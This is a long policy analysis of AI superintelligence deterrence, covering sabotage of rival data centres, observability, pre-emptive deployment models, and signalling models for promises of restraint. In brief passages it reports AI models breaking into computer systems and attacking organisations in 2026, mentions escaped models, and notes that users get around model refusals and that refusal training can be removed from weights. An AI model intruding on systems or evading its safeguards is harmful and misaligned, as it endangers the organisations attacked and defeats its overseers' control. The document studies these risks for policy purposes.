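The proposal also includes measures to keep the arrangement stable. States would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would prepare cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They would keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited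 missile defences in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable. Moving a large data centre underground would in any case take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads all this as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. But a forecast of sabotage restrains a state only if that state believes it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws on work by Michael Mazarr of RAND to test the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. They concern whether the line a rival must not cross is clear and visible, whether the threatening state can and will act, and whether the rival's government considers consequences and would find the threat greater than the prize. Schelling's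 requirement of an assurance should be added to these conditions.

### A line both sides can recognise

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this line comes very late, since the leader might gain a decisive advantage soon after crossing it. AI also takes over research gradually. If it does 70 per cent of the work this year and 80 per cent next year, no particular month gives a rival an obvious reason to attack. Amodei remarked that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which could be true of a company near the line or far from it.

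Moving the line back to models that could automate research creates another difficulty because, as MIRI points out, developers improve many abilities at once. A company that trains a better programming model for its customers also gets a better assistant for AI research, whether or not it wanted one. Developers can also add abilities after the main training, so even an honest company may not know in advance whether a model will cross the line.

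Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise apply inexact words such as "reasonable" every day. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold, but expect governments to refine a rough line by talking to each other.

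A vague threat can deter, but a vague line on research automation leaves an ambitious government free to decide that it has not crossed it yet. Research automation goes on inside a company and has no obvious moment of arrival, whereas both governments would recognise a blackout, even if they disagreed about how bad it was. The survival of the power grid is also weak evidence that vague threats deter, since rivals may have had no wish to attack it.

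Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Foreigners could more easily see when a state had crossed such a line, but states would have to give up some benefits of AI to respect it. Threats to enforce it would also be less credible. A government might risk war to stop a rival from building a superintelligence next month, but few would believe that it would do so over a half-built data centre that might never train one. Pachocki's perplexity limit would set an exact threshold, but a foreign government could not measure a model's perplexity without access to the model.

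### Knowing that a rival has crossed it

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers how well the United States and China could follow each other's progress. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, published this criticism of his own proposal. It argues that spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built for far less than American companies were spending. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

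A government might mistake a rival's chip purchases for a bid for dominance and attack, when the chips were meant for a national cloud service. It might also miss a real bid that uses a new method, and do nothing. To use invented numbers, suppose one large project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and an intelligence service detects 80 per cent of those but also raises the alarm over 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Among 1,000 projects it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of its alarms would be correct. False alarms will outnumber correct ones whenever real bids are rare and the service is only fairly accurate.

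Errors are more dangerous when AI progress is fast. Abecassis and AI Frontiers warn that recursive self-improvement might happen too quickly for spies to keep up, perhaps within days. Each government could then conclude that it must attack on weak evidence because the other might be about to do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would reduce the problem.

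That defence is only partly convincing. Poor visibility causes fear in any race, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each false alarm more dangerous. It also gives states more reason to hide their work or spread false reports that they have fallen behind. Espionage does not solve this, because the target cannot easily tell whether a spy wants to measure its progress or copy its work.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspection. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat would be workable only with the access it is supposed to secure. His objection is strongest if the threat covers only dangerous projects that nobody can identify. A state could instead threaten every large data centre that refused inspectors. This would be easier to enforce, but it would also threaten ordinary commercial services.

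The incidents of 2026 suggest that it would be hard to judge the abilities of a rival's AI models from outside. Anthropic took about three months to notice that one of its models had broken into a real computer system. A foreign intelligence service would have less access than the company had, though it might be looking harder.

### Stopping a project for long enough

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes it not worth doing even if it succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while attacking a rival's unrelated industries is punishment. Abecassis, citing Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, notes that denial is usually more stable if the threatening state can achieve it.

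He doubts that it can. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version and try again. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere.

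Hendrycks and Khoja think attackers would do better than this. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars of equipment in buildings too large and hot to hide, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Correcting these weaknesses would slow a developer down. Hendrycks and Khoja also require less of sabotage than their critics do, since they want it only to delay superintelligence for some years while states arrange something more reliable.

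The delay that sabotage must cause depends on the gap between the rivals. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack sets it back four months, it keeps a two-month lead and learns where its defences failed. If the attack sets it back nine months, the attacker takes a three-month lead and becomes the obvious target for the next attack. Sabotage can therefore delay the race without deciding who wins, so the threat has to remain effective for as long as both states could build the system.

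If denial fails, the threatening state must fall back on punishment, which Abecassis expects to be far more dangerous. A government that expects permanent security from superintelligence, or fears subjugation without it, might accept a great deal of punishment. He acknowledges that leaders often dislike risk and might be deterred by a high chance of wasting an enormous investment. But fear of a rival's success could equally make them reckless.

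### Risking a war

A state that attacks its rival's data centres must expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike would be even more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk America reaching superintelligence first than risk nuclear war. If Washington believes this, it will treat a Chinese threat to attack its data centres as a bluff.

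The earlier figures show how much the decision to attack depends on information. Suppose the threatening state would lose 100 units if it were dominated and 200 if there were a war. If an alarm is correct 30 per cent of the time and an attack works half the time, attacking prevents an average loss of 15 units, so the state should attack only if the chance of war is below 7.5 per cent. If it knew that the rival had crossed the line, it could accept a chance of war of up to 25 per cent. Better inspection would therefore make the threat more credible and reduce mistaken attacks.

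Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases to show that fear of a rival's rise can make extreme measures thinkable. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States carried out neither attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with before 1964. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be riskier.

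The ladder is meant to get around this difficulty by starting with steps that require few resources and are unlikely to cause a war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival can learn from the early attacks themselves that it has gone too far. They also expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, for now, most people regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

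The steps a state would take most readily may also be the least persuasive. Quek found that a low cost usually did not make a threat more credible, and a minor cyberattack could look like reluctance to do more. Sabotage that the target mistakes for a fault conveys nothing. To make its resolve clear, the attacker would have to do something visible and costly, which would also increase the risk of escalation.

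The threatened state can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy, which they call risky, in which America would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects while protecting the projects and hiding their progress. If China had publicly promised to attack at a certain point and America had publicly promised to retaliate, both would have tied their hands, because neither could back down without embarrassment.

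### Sparing a state that complies

In a RAND paper that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raise the most serious difficulty with using the threat of sabotage to change a rival's behaviour. A state that halted its project would bear "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the project either way.

A threat of sabotage can work even if the sabotage is fairly unreliable, provided the target state is assured of a good enough outcome if it stops. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to that state and the remaining work costs 5. If stopping leaves the state with nothing, it should continue unless sabotage has at least a 95 per cent chance of success. If stopping is worth 40, because the state keeps its ordinary AI industry and its rival stops as well, a 55 per cent chance is enough to make stopping the better choice.

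Hendrycks and colleagues propose sparing data centres that only run consumer services, and inspection would help attackers identify them. But a state that stops its AI project also needs to know that the threatening state will not finish one of its own, which would require whoever is ahead to promise restraint.

Secrecy further weakens the assurance that attacks will stop if the target complies. An unidentified attacker cannot promise to stop, and a government that does not know who attacked it, or why, cannot tell which concession would end the attacks. It may reasonably conclude that they will continue whatever it does. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody can trace an attack, because a state that expects its project to fail will be discouraged whoever is responsible. This is true of deterrence by denial, which does not depend on that assurance.

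In reply to the RAND criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection. They say that if it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. The extra expense would slow it down, but fortification would do little to confirm hostility, because a peaceful state that had heard its rivals discuss sabotage would also protect its data centres.

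Commercial developers also have good reasons to improve security. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to keep models away from terrorists, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their systems in 2026 after their models attacked other organisations. A Chinese official could see those measures as an attempt to make American projects impossible to sabotage. It will be hard to build defences that stop criminals and escaped models but leave a project open to a foreign intelligence service.

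### When pre-emption means deploying first

A state that fears losing the race could try to win it by deploying its own system before it is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a working paper by Tan (2025, revised May 2026), studies this kind of pre-emption. Neither state in the paper's model can attack the other's project.

The first state to deploy AGI (the leader) pays a cost *I* and, in the simplest version, takes the whole prize *V* if the system is safe. The system is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in which each state loses *D*. The leader's expected payoff is therefore *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The follower gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −(1 − *π*)*D*.

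A state deploys when leading is worth more than following. The catastrophe term appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out. The state therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. If *I* is 1 and *π* is 0.5, the threshold is 2, however large *D* is.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If a state that holds back stays at peace, waiting is worth zero, so no terms cancel and the state strikes first only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With the same values of *I* and *π*, that threshold rises from 12 to 102 as *D* rises from 10 to 100, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

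The AI result comes from assuming that the rival will deploy if this state waits and that the rival's system will be just as dangerous, so waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues reached a different result because their model lets a state pause and still win safely. Tan mentions a similar result in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which concerns states that have not yet started racing.

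When *D* is 10 and the prize is between 2 and 12, a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". When *D* is 100, the range is 2 to 102. Tan subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when proving that the region widens as *D* increases, but the result is correct.

A state deploys sooner if it thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts the chances at 50 and 45 per cent respectively, its threshold falls from 2 to 1 when *D* is 10 and to zero when *D* is 20, so the more it fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. Tan also expects a limited accident to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs.

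Sabotage could change the assumption about waiting, because a state that waits might still stop its rival. The table adds sabotage to Tan's model, on the generous assumptions that it has no downside for the attacker and stops half of all deployments. It shows how large the prize must be for a state to deploy.

| Situation | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike | 12 | 102 |
| AI race without sabotage | 2 | 2 |
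| AI race in which only this state can sabotage | 7 | 52 |
| AI race in which both states can sabotage | 4 | 4 |

If only one state can sabotage, waiting becomes safer for that state, and the size of the catastrophe affects its decision again. If both can, sabotage halves the risk of catastrophe whichever of them tries to deploy, so the size of the catastrophe again has no effect on the decision. The threshold still doubles, because a state that tries to lead now pays for a project that its rival will stop half the time. If sabotage worked nine times in ten, the threshold would be 20. Within this model, mutual sabotage restrains states because their projects will probably fail, and fear of a shared catastrophe does not restrain them further.

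Tan also considers a financial penalty that only the leader pays, if its system is unsafe. This penalty does not cancel out either. When *D* is 10, a penalty of 20 raises the threshold to 22, the point at which deployment would benefit the two states together. Retaliation against the leader's other industries could have a similar effect, but it would also penalise a leader whose system was safe and bring back the risk of war.

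Tan finds that better information about a rival can make a state more or less careful. A state that sees its rival is far behind can spend more time on safety, but a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe system at once. A laggard that could sabotage the leader would have an alternative to doing so, which is probably the strongest argument for MAIM in this model. But it would face the same fear and time pressure when deciding whether to attack.

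### A think tank's text as a clue to policy

Attacks on Chinese AI projects became a public controversy in August 2026 through *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes had been a national security adviser to Vice President Joe Biden. CNAS (2026) describes the report as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, a subject it says has received too little rigorous attention.

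Stokes considers what Washington could do if China were about to reach AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests trying to sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, reports that he thinks this because states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice short of war. Missiles and bombs are his final and most dangerous option. He writes that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed, and that policymakers should think through such situations in advance, as they did with nuclear weapons.

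Both outlets' headlines presented this as advice to bomb China, although the sentences they quote rank the options by danger. Dir.bg also reports that Stokes does not examine how China would probably respond to bombing. That would be a large omission, because the credibility of an American threat to bomb depends largely on the expected response.

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, treats the report as a possible preview of official policy. It points to Stokes's time in government and to Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS and later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It interprets Stokes's statement that his task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he set out to influence policy. The editorial also calls talk of attacking civilian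 infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism.

Stokes's report does not commit Washington to anything. He cannot order an attack, and if the government ignores the report, nobody can accuse it of backing down. The report is also only weak evidence of Washington's plans. People and ideas do move between think tanks and government, as the newspaper says, but think tanks routinely study unlikely wars. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Washington is planning such attacks, and that a report like this has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if it is and a 50 per cent chance if it is not. Reading the report should then raise Beijing's estimate only to about 6 per cent.

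The report is mainly evidence that respectable people in Washington can publicly discuss sabotaging Chinese AI projects. A Chinese planner could reasonably take that as a reason to protect data centres, even if the chance of an attack was small. But as a threat it lacks the parts that might change China's behaviour, because no official has said what China must avoid doing or promised to spare its data centres if it complies. If readers assume that succeeding at AI is itself forbidden, China has nothing to gain from restraint.

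The signal would be more informative if the government wrote the option into its military doctrine, or if a serving official repeated it and named a condition. An administration could also let a think tank test an idea it wanted to be able to disown, but the editorial contains no evidence that anyone in government was involved in the report.

American readers face a similar problem with the editorial. Global Times declares that China "will not let this fantasy succeed" but does not specify a response, so China loses nothing by making the statement and does not commit itself to any action. The newspaper may be repeating the leadership's view, or it may have found a useful example of American hostility. It is too close to the Party for foreigners to ignore, but an editorial is not a decision by the Chinese government.

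### Missiles and Amazon's data centres

TechRadar mentions that Iranian missiles hit Amazon Web Services data centres and knocked American military capabilities offline. If that account is right, a government has already treated commercial data centres as military targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that such data centres will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

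But the strikes are weak evidence about whether threats work. TechRadar does not report any Iranian warning beforehand. If Iran gave none, there was no threat to believe or doubt. If it did warn the United States or Amazon, the strikes would show that it carried out its threat and that the threat had failed to get what Iran wanted. Testing deterrence would require knowing what Iran demanded, whether it offered to spare the data centres in return, and how the Americans responded before the strikes.

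Knocking services offline is also easier than stopping an AI project. Even a short outage harms customers who need the service that day, but a developer that loses a data centre can resume training elsewhere if it has kept a copy of its work.

The case is an even weaker guide to relations between the United States and China. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the United States could respond without risking a nuclear exchange. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of pre-emption, the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, has the same limitation. Neither case shows whether a nuclear-armed state would bomb another nuclear-armed state's data centres.

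## Promises not to use a decisive lead

Deterrence by sabotage depends on a promise of restraint from whoever is ahead. That promise has to hold even when the leader may be too strong for others to punish for breaking it. In a paper dated 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could make such a promise believable.

The paper is about decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one state could impose its preferred outcomes on the others and keep that position. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI can provide one, because the leader would also have to protect itself from a disastrous retaliatory attack. But a rival that believes AI can provide one might start a preventive war, even if it is wrong. The rival's worst fear is that the leader will threaten its survival as a country, which Patell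 and Guest call trampling. They define restraint as a decision not to trample anyone, even with AI that would make it easy. The United States could still build that AI and use it for anything less extreme.

Some Americans may see such a promise as a concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that a war with a near-equal would be very damaging to the United States even if it won, so the country benefits from making such a war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

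### Why a large lead weakens a promise

A penalty that would restrain a state today may mean little to it once it is dominant. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Suppose the United States deposits a sum equal to 5 per cent of its annual output, to be forfeited if it tramples a rival. If AI then multiplies American output tenfold, the deposit is worth only 0.5 per cent of annual output. Reputation may also matter less, because other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain. A dominant state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since it may prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but that reason is probably too weak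 to make the promise convincing on its own.

The type-shift problem is that the leading state's aims may change. Most signalling models treat these aims, the state's "type", as fixed, but elections replace presidents, and officials change their minds. A president who sincerely promises restraint cannot guarantee that a successor will keep the promise. A rival may also expect dominance itself to make American leaders more aggressive. No official has ever held so much power, so past conduct is a poor guide to how anyone would use it.

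### A game with three stages

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling model, in which a state tries to prove that it will fight. In their version, state A is approaching a decisive lead and tries to prove to its rival, state B, that it will not use that lead.

1. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B does not. A chooses a signal of size *m*.
2. B observes the signal and either starts a preventive war or waits. A war ends the game and costs each side *c*.
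3. If B has waited, A obtains its decisive lead and either uses it against B or leaves it unused. Using it gives an aggressive A a gain of *V*<sub>D</sub> and a restrained A nothing. B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than a war would have cost it.

The paper doesn't give the payoffs numerical values. In the invented example below, *c* is 10, *V*<sub>D</sub> is 50 and *V*<sub>B</sub> is 40. A has tied its hands, so it loses *m* only if it uses its lead.

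| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B waits and A uses its lead | −*m* | 50 − *m* | −40 |
| B waits and A leaves its lead unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive A gains nothing by using its lead. Both types make the pledge and keep it, so B has no reason to attack even though it still does not know which type it faces. With a penalty of only 30, an aggressive A would make the pledge, break it and still gain 20.

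No penalty can separate the types in this version of the game. An aggressive A would always rather make the pledge than face a war, because at worst it can leave its lead unused and get zero. To make separation possible, Patell and Guest suppose that an aggressive A loses *r* if it leaves the lead unused, perhaps because it fears that B will build powerful AI of its own. An aggressive A then refuses the pledge only if war, which gives it −10, is no worse than keeping the pledge or breaking it. This requires *r* to be at least 10 and *m* to be at least 60. If *r* were 15 and *m* only 55, an aggressive A would make the pledge and break it, because it would lose 5 rather than the 10 it would lose in a war.

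An audience usually wants a signal to separate aggressive states from restrained ones, but here separation leads to war because B attacks any state that refuses the pledge. Peace with both types requires a penalty large enough to make an aggressive state behave like a restrained one. The more an aggressive state fears being overtaken, the larger the penalty must be. If *r* is 5, for example, *m* must be at least 55.

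### Why only some costs restrain an aggressive state

Suppose A tries to prove its restraint by paying a sunk cost. A restrained A gains nothing from its lead, so it will pay at most 10 to avoid a war that would cost it 10. An aggressive A will pay up to 60, because avoiding the war saves it 10 and lets it collect 50 later. Both would pay 8, but only the aggressive state would pay 30, and it would still make a profit of 20. No payment deters only the aggressive state, because it has more to gain from being believed. In the earlier laboratory example, the honest sender had more to gain.

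Installment costs fail for the same reason. A incurs them later whether or not it uses its lead. The table compares the four mechanisms when *r* is zero.

| Mechanism | Cost to a state that keeps its word | What an aggressive state gains by using its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 0 | 50 − *m* |
| Sunk cost | *m* | 50 |
| Installment cost | *m* | 50 |
| Reducible cost | 0, once it has its money back | 50 − *m* |

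A reducible cost works like a deposit that A forfeits if it uses its lead. As with tied hands, a deposit of 50 restrains both types, and separation requires a deposit of 60 and an *r* of at least 10. Unlike a public pledge, a deposit does not depend on voters or foreign governments caring about a broken promise.

A deposit also creates a new risk for the sender. In the model, A loses its deposit if B attacks anyway, so a deposit of 50 would raise A's loss in a war from 10 to 60. A real agreement would need to refund a state whose rival attacked first, and the holder of the deposit would then have to decide who had started the war.

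### When the leader changes

To represent type shift, Patell and Guest assume that a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability *p* after B has decided to wait. B then expects to lose 40*p* by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it attacks if *p* exceeds *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, which is 10/40, or 25 per cent.

The combined risk from several changes of leader could exceed that limit even if each change seemed fairly safe. If every presidential election had a 10 per cent chance of bringing in someone who would abuse the lead, the chance of electing at least one such person would be 19 per cent after two elections and 27 per cent after three. The risk therefore depends on how long the lead lasts. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

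They present the 25 per cent limit as one way the peaceful outcome under tied hands can break down. But that outcome already requires a penalty of at least 50, so a leader who turned aggressive and stood to gain 50 would still have no reason to use the lead. B could therefore safely wait however large *p* was. The promise fails only if the new leader's gain exceeds the penalty, which could happen if the new leader valued dominance at 80 while the penalty was 55, or if economic growth had cut the effective penalty from 55 to 20.

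B's decision should therefore depend on how likely A is to become aggressive enough to accept the penalty, *m*. If *p* is 40 per cent but only half of those aggressive leaders would value dominance above *m*, that chance is 20 per cent and B waits. A larger penalty does help against type shift, but the paper's formula doesn't show this because it leaves out *m*.

The margin has to be wider if an aggressive leader loses something by leaving its lead unused. With *m* at 60 and *r* at 15, the two types separate at the start. But a restrained state that made the pledge and later turned aggressive would lose 10 by breaking it and 15 by keeping it, so it would break the pledge unless the penalty were at least 65. The formula also assumes B is sure that A was restrained at first. B can't learn this from the pledge if both types make it. If there were a 20 per cent chance that A was already aggressive,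 and a 10 per cent chance that it would become aggressive if it wasn't already, the total chance of A being aggressive would be 28 per cent. B would then attack if it thought the penalty too small to restrain an aggressive leader.

### Limits built into AI systems

The most ambitious proposals would take the choice away from future leaders. Patell and Guest call a step a "foreclosure guarantee" if it makes trampling impossible or extremely difficult, even for a state that would otherwise have a decisive lead. If such a guarantee worked, it would hold however much the state stood to gain from trampling and whoever became president. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lacked certain capabilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or that they would refuse to use such capabilities even when their operators asked.

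Neither guarantee is possible with present methods. Dangerous capabilities tend to appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove or suppress them deliberately. Users also regularly get models to do things their developers meant to prevent. A model that never designed a weapon could still make discoveries in physics or chemistry that engineers turned into one. It could also help build a successor without the limits. To prevent this, every generation of AI would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked them. Patell and Guest warn that this requirement could make mistakes in a system's goals harder to correct, and that somebody could use it to lock in bad principles. The rival would also need to be confident that America had no secret model without the limits.

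A more modest proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, which describe how a developer wants its models to behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest think such a clause would send a signal even if Americans could get around it fairly easily.

That seems optimistic, because the clause would be easy to write, a company could amend it as Anthropic amended its pledge to pause, and anyone with a model's weights can undo the training behind its refusals with little effort. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use makes the clause even less convincing, since a Chinese official could reasonably expect the American military to demand a version of the model without it.

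The clause would deserve more trust if the government adopted it for its own systems. Patell and Guest suggest that officials could minimize access to unrestricted models, have auditors monitor any removal of the limits, and follow a public procedure for changing the specification. If the government did this after its dispute with Anthropic, it would be giving up something it had fought for, which would make the signal more informative. Special chips could enforce some limits more firmly, but they may take several more years to develop.

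### Checks on the president

Changes to American institutions could make trampling slower and harder to hide. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through special access programmes, and it may tell only a few people on the relevant congressional committees about some of these programmes. Patell and Guest propose that the Pentagon no longer be allowed to limit disclosure in this way for weapons developed with AI. They also propose appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over the use of force.

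The existing rules leave large gaps. Presidents ordered air strikes in Libya in 2011, in Syria in 2018 and against Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 without prior approval from Congress. Government lawyers argued that the Libyan operation did not amount to "hostilities", so the usual 60-day limit did not apply. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a surprise attack with AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can restrict notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders and keep renewing the restriction.

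Closing these gaps would help with type shift, because an aggressive president would also need Congress to agree to an attack. If there were a 30 per cent chance of such a president and a 50 per cent chance that Congress would agree, the combined chance would be 15 per cent, below B's limit of 25. That calculation assumes the two chances are independent, which is doubtful when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. Congress could also repeal the law, or a president could ignore it. After the strikes of the past 15 years, foreign governments have reason to expect a president to find a way around it.

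New rules could also alarm the rivals they are meant to reassure. If the Pentagon suddenly restricted the use of weapons designed by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest accept this risk because they think the restriction would be weak evidence, and a rival couldn't tell from it whether the US was close to a decisive lead or to an ordinary new weapon.

### Deposits, restricted weapons and automatic penalties

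Escrow would put the model's deposit into practice. An independent third party would hold American assets and return them only if the United States kept its promise. If the return date were fixed, an aggressive government could wait, collect its assets and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that could stay in place indefinitely while its owner kept using it. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and operate them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

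The deposit would still have to be worth at least as much as dominance, and no government is likely to hand over that much. Chips also become obsolete, so the deposit would lose value unless the United States kept sending newer ones. A state with a decisive lead might also take its assets back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack on the rival began, but it would have to be willing to defy the strongest country in the world.

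Another proposal would restrict the weapons themselves. Eric Drexler described the idea of an active shield in 1987, meaning a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A rival would have to verify the restriction and be sure that America had no unrestricted weapons to use instead. The sensors that detect an attack would also have to be ones that neither side could fool, because the owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons and the rival might hide its own attack to keep them locked.

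Active shields would also have to make up most of the arsenal, and a partial system might be worse than none. If the United States attacked first with ordinary weapons, its shields might classify the rival's retaliation as aggression and help block it, making a first strike safer. A missile that disables itself in a particular country's airspace is harder to fool because it only has to detect its own location. But it could not be used to retaliate against that country either, so a government would probably accept this limit on only some of its missiles.

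Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by locking or destroying the attacker's own assets. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike could cut the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest cite the UN sanctions on Iran as a precedent. Under a 2015 resolution, if any party to the nuclear deal complained, the sanctions would return automatically after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They add that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that has broken into American infrastructure, may already provide a manual form of degradation.

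An automatic penalty would cause losses through false alarms. Suppose a false alarm would destroy assets worth 50 and had a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year. The expected loss would be 1 a year. If a war would cause a loss of 10, the penalty would be worth having only if it cut the yearly chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. A rival would also have a motive to fake the trigger. Letting somebody cancel the penalty would reduce these dangers, but an aggressive government might then cancel it too.

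Patell and Guest call all three mechanisms speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and are not sure that it should.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

The model is a hard test because B knows that A will obtain a decisive lead. Real governments are less certain. A rival may doubt that such a lead is possible, that the United States will get it, or that an American government would use it to dominate others. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make restraint much easier to demonstrate, since the United States only has to keep the rival's overall fear below the level at which the rival would go to war.

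Suppose B gives each of these three claims an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three are true is then 51 per cent, so B attacks. To bring that combined chance below 25 per cent, American promises would have to reduce the third estimate to 39 per cent. If B were certain that the lead was possible and that the United States would get it, the promises would have to reduce the third estimate below 25 per cent.

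Hendrycks and Khoja reject such promises. They write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", and that American assurances would not comfort Russia. They are probably right that no promise could earn complete trust, but a rival needs much less trust than that to decide against starting a war. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a state could build trust by demonstrating restraint.

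War is also a worse option for B than the example suggests. If an attack has only an even chance of stopping the American project, B's limit rises from 25 to 50 per cent. If war would cost B more than American dominance would, B never attacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that fear of AI will cause a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them fighting a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that states might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

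The main weakness in relying on uncertainty is that doubts about American capabilities may disappear just when the danger of war is greatest, and there may then be little time left to build trust in American intentions. If B puts each of the three chances at 50 per cent, the overall risk is 12.5 per cent and B waits. If B then learns that a decisive lead is possible and that the United States is about to get one, the risk rises to 50 per cent.

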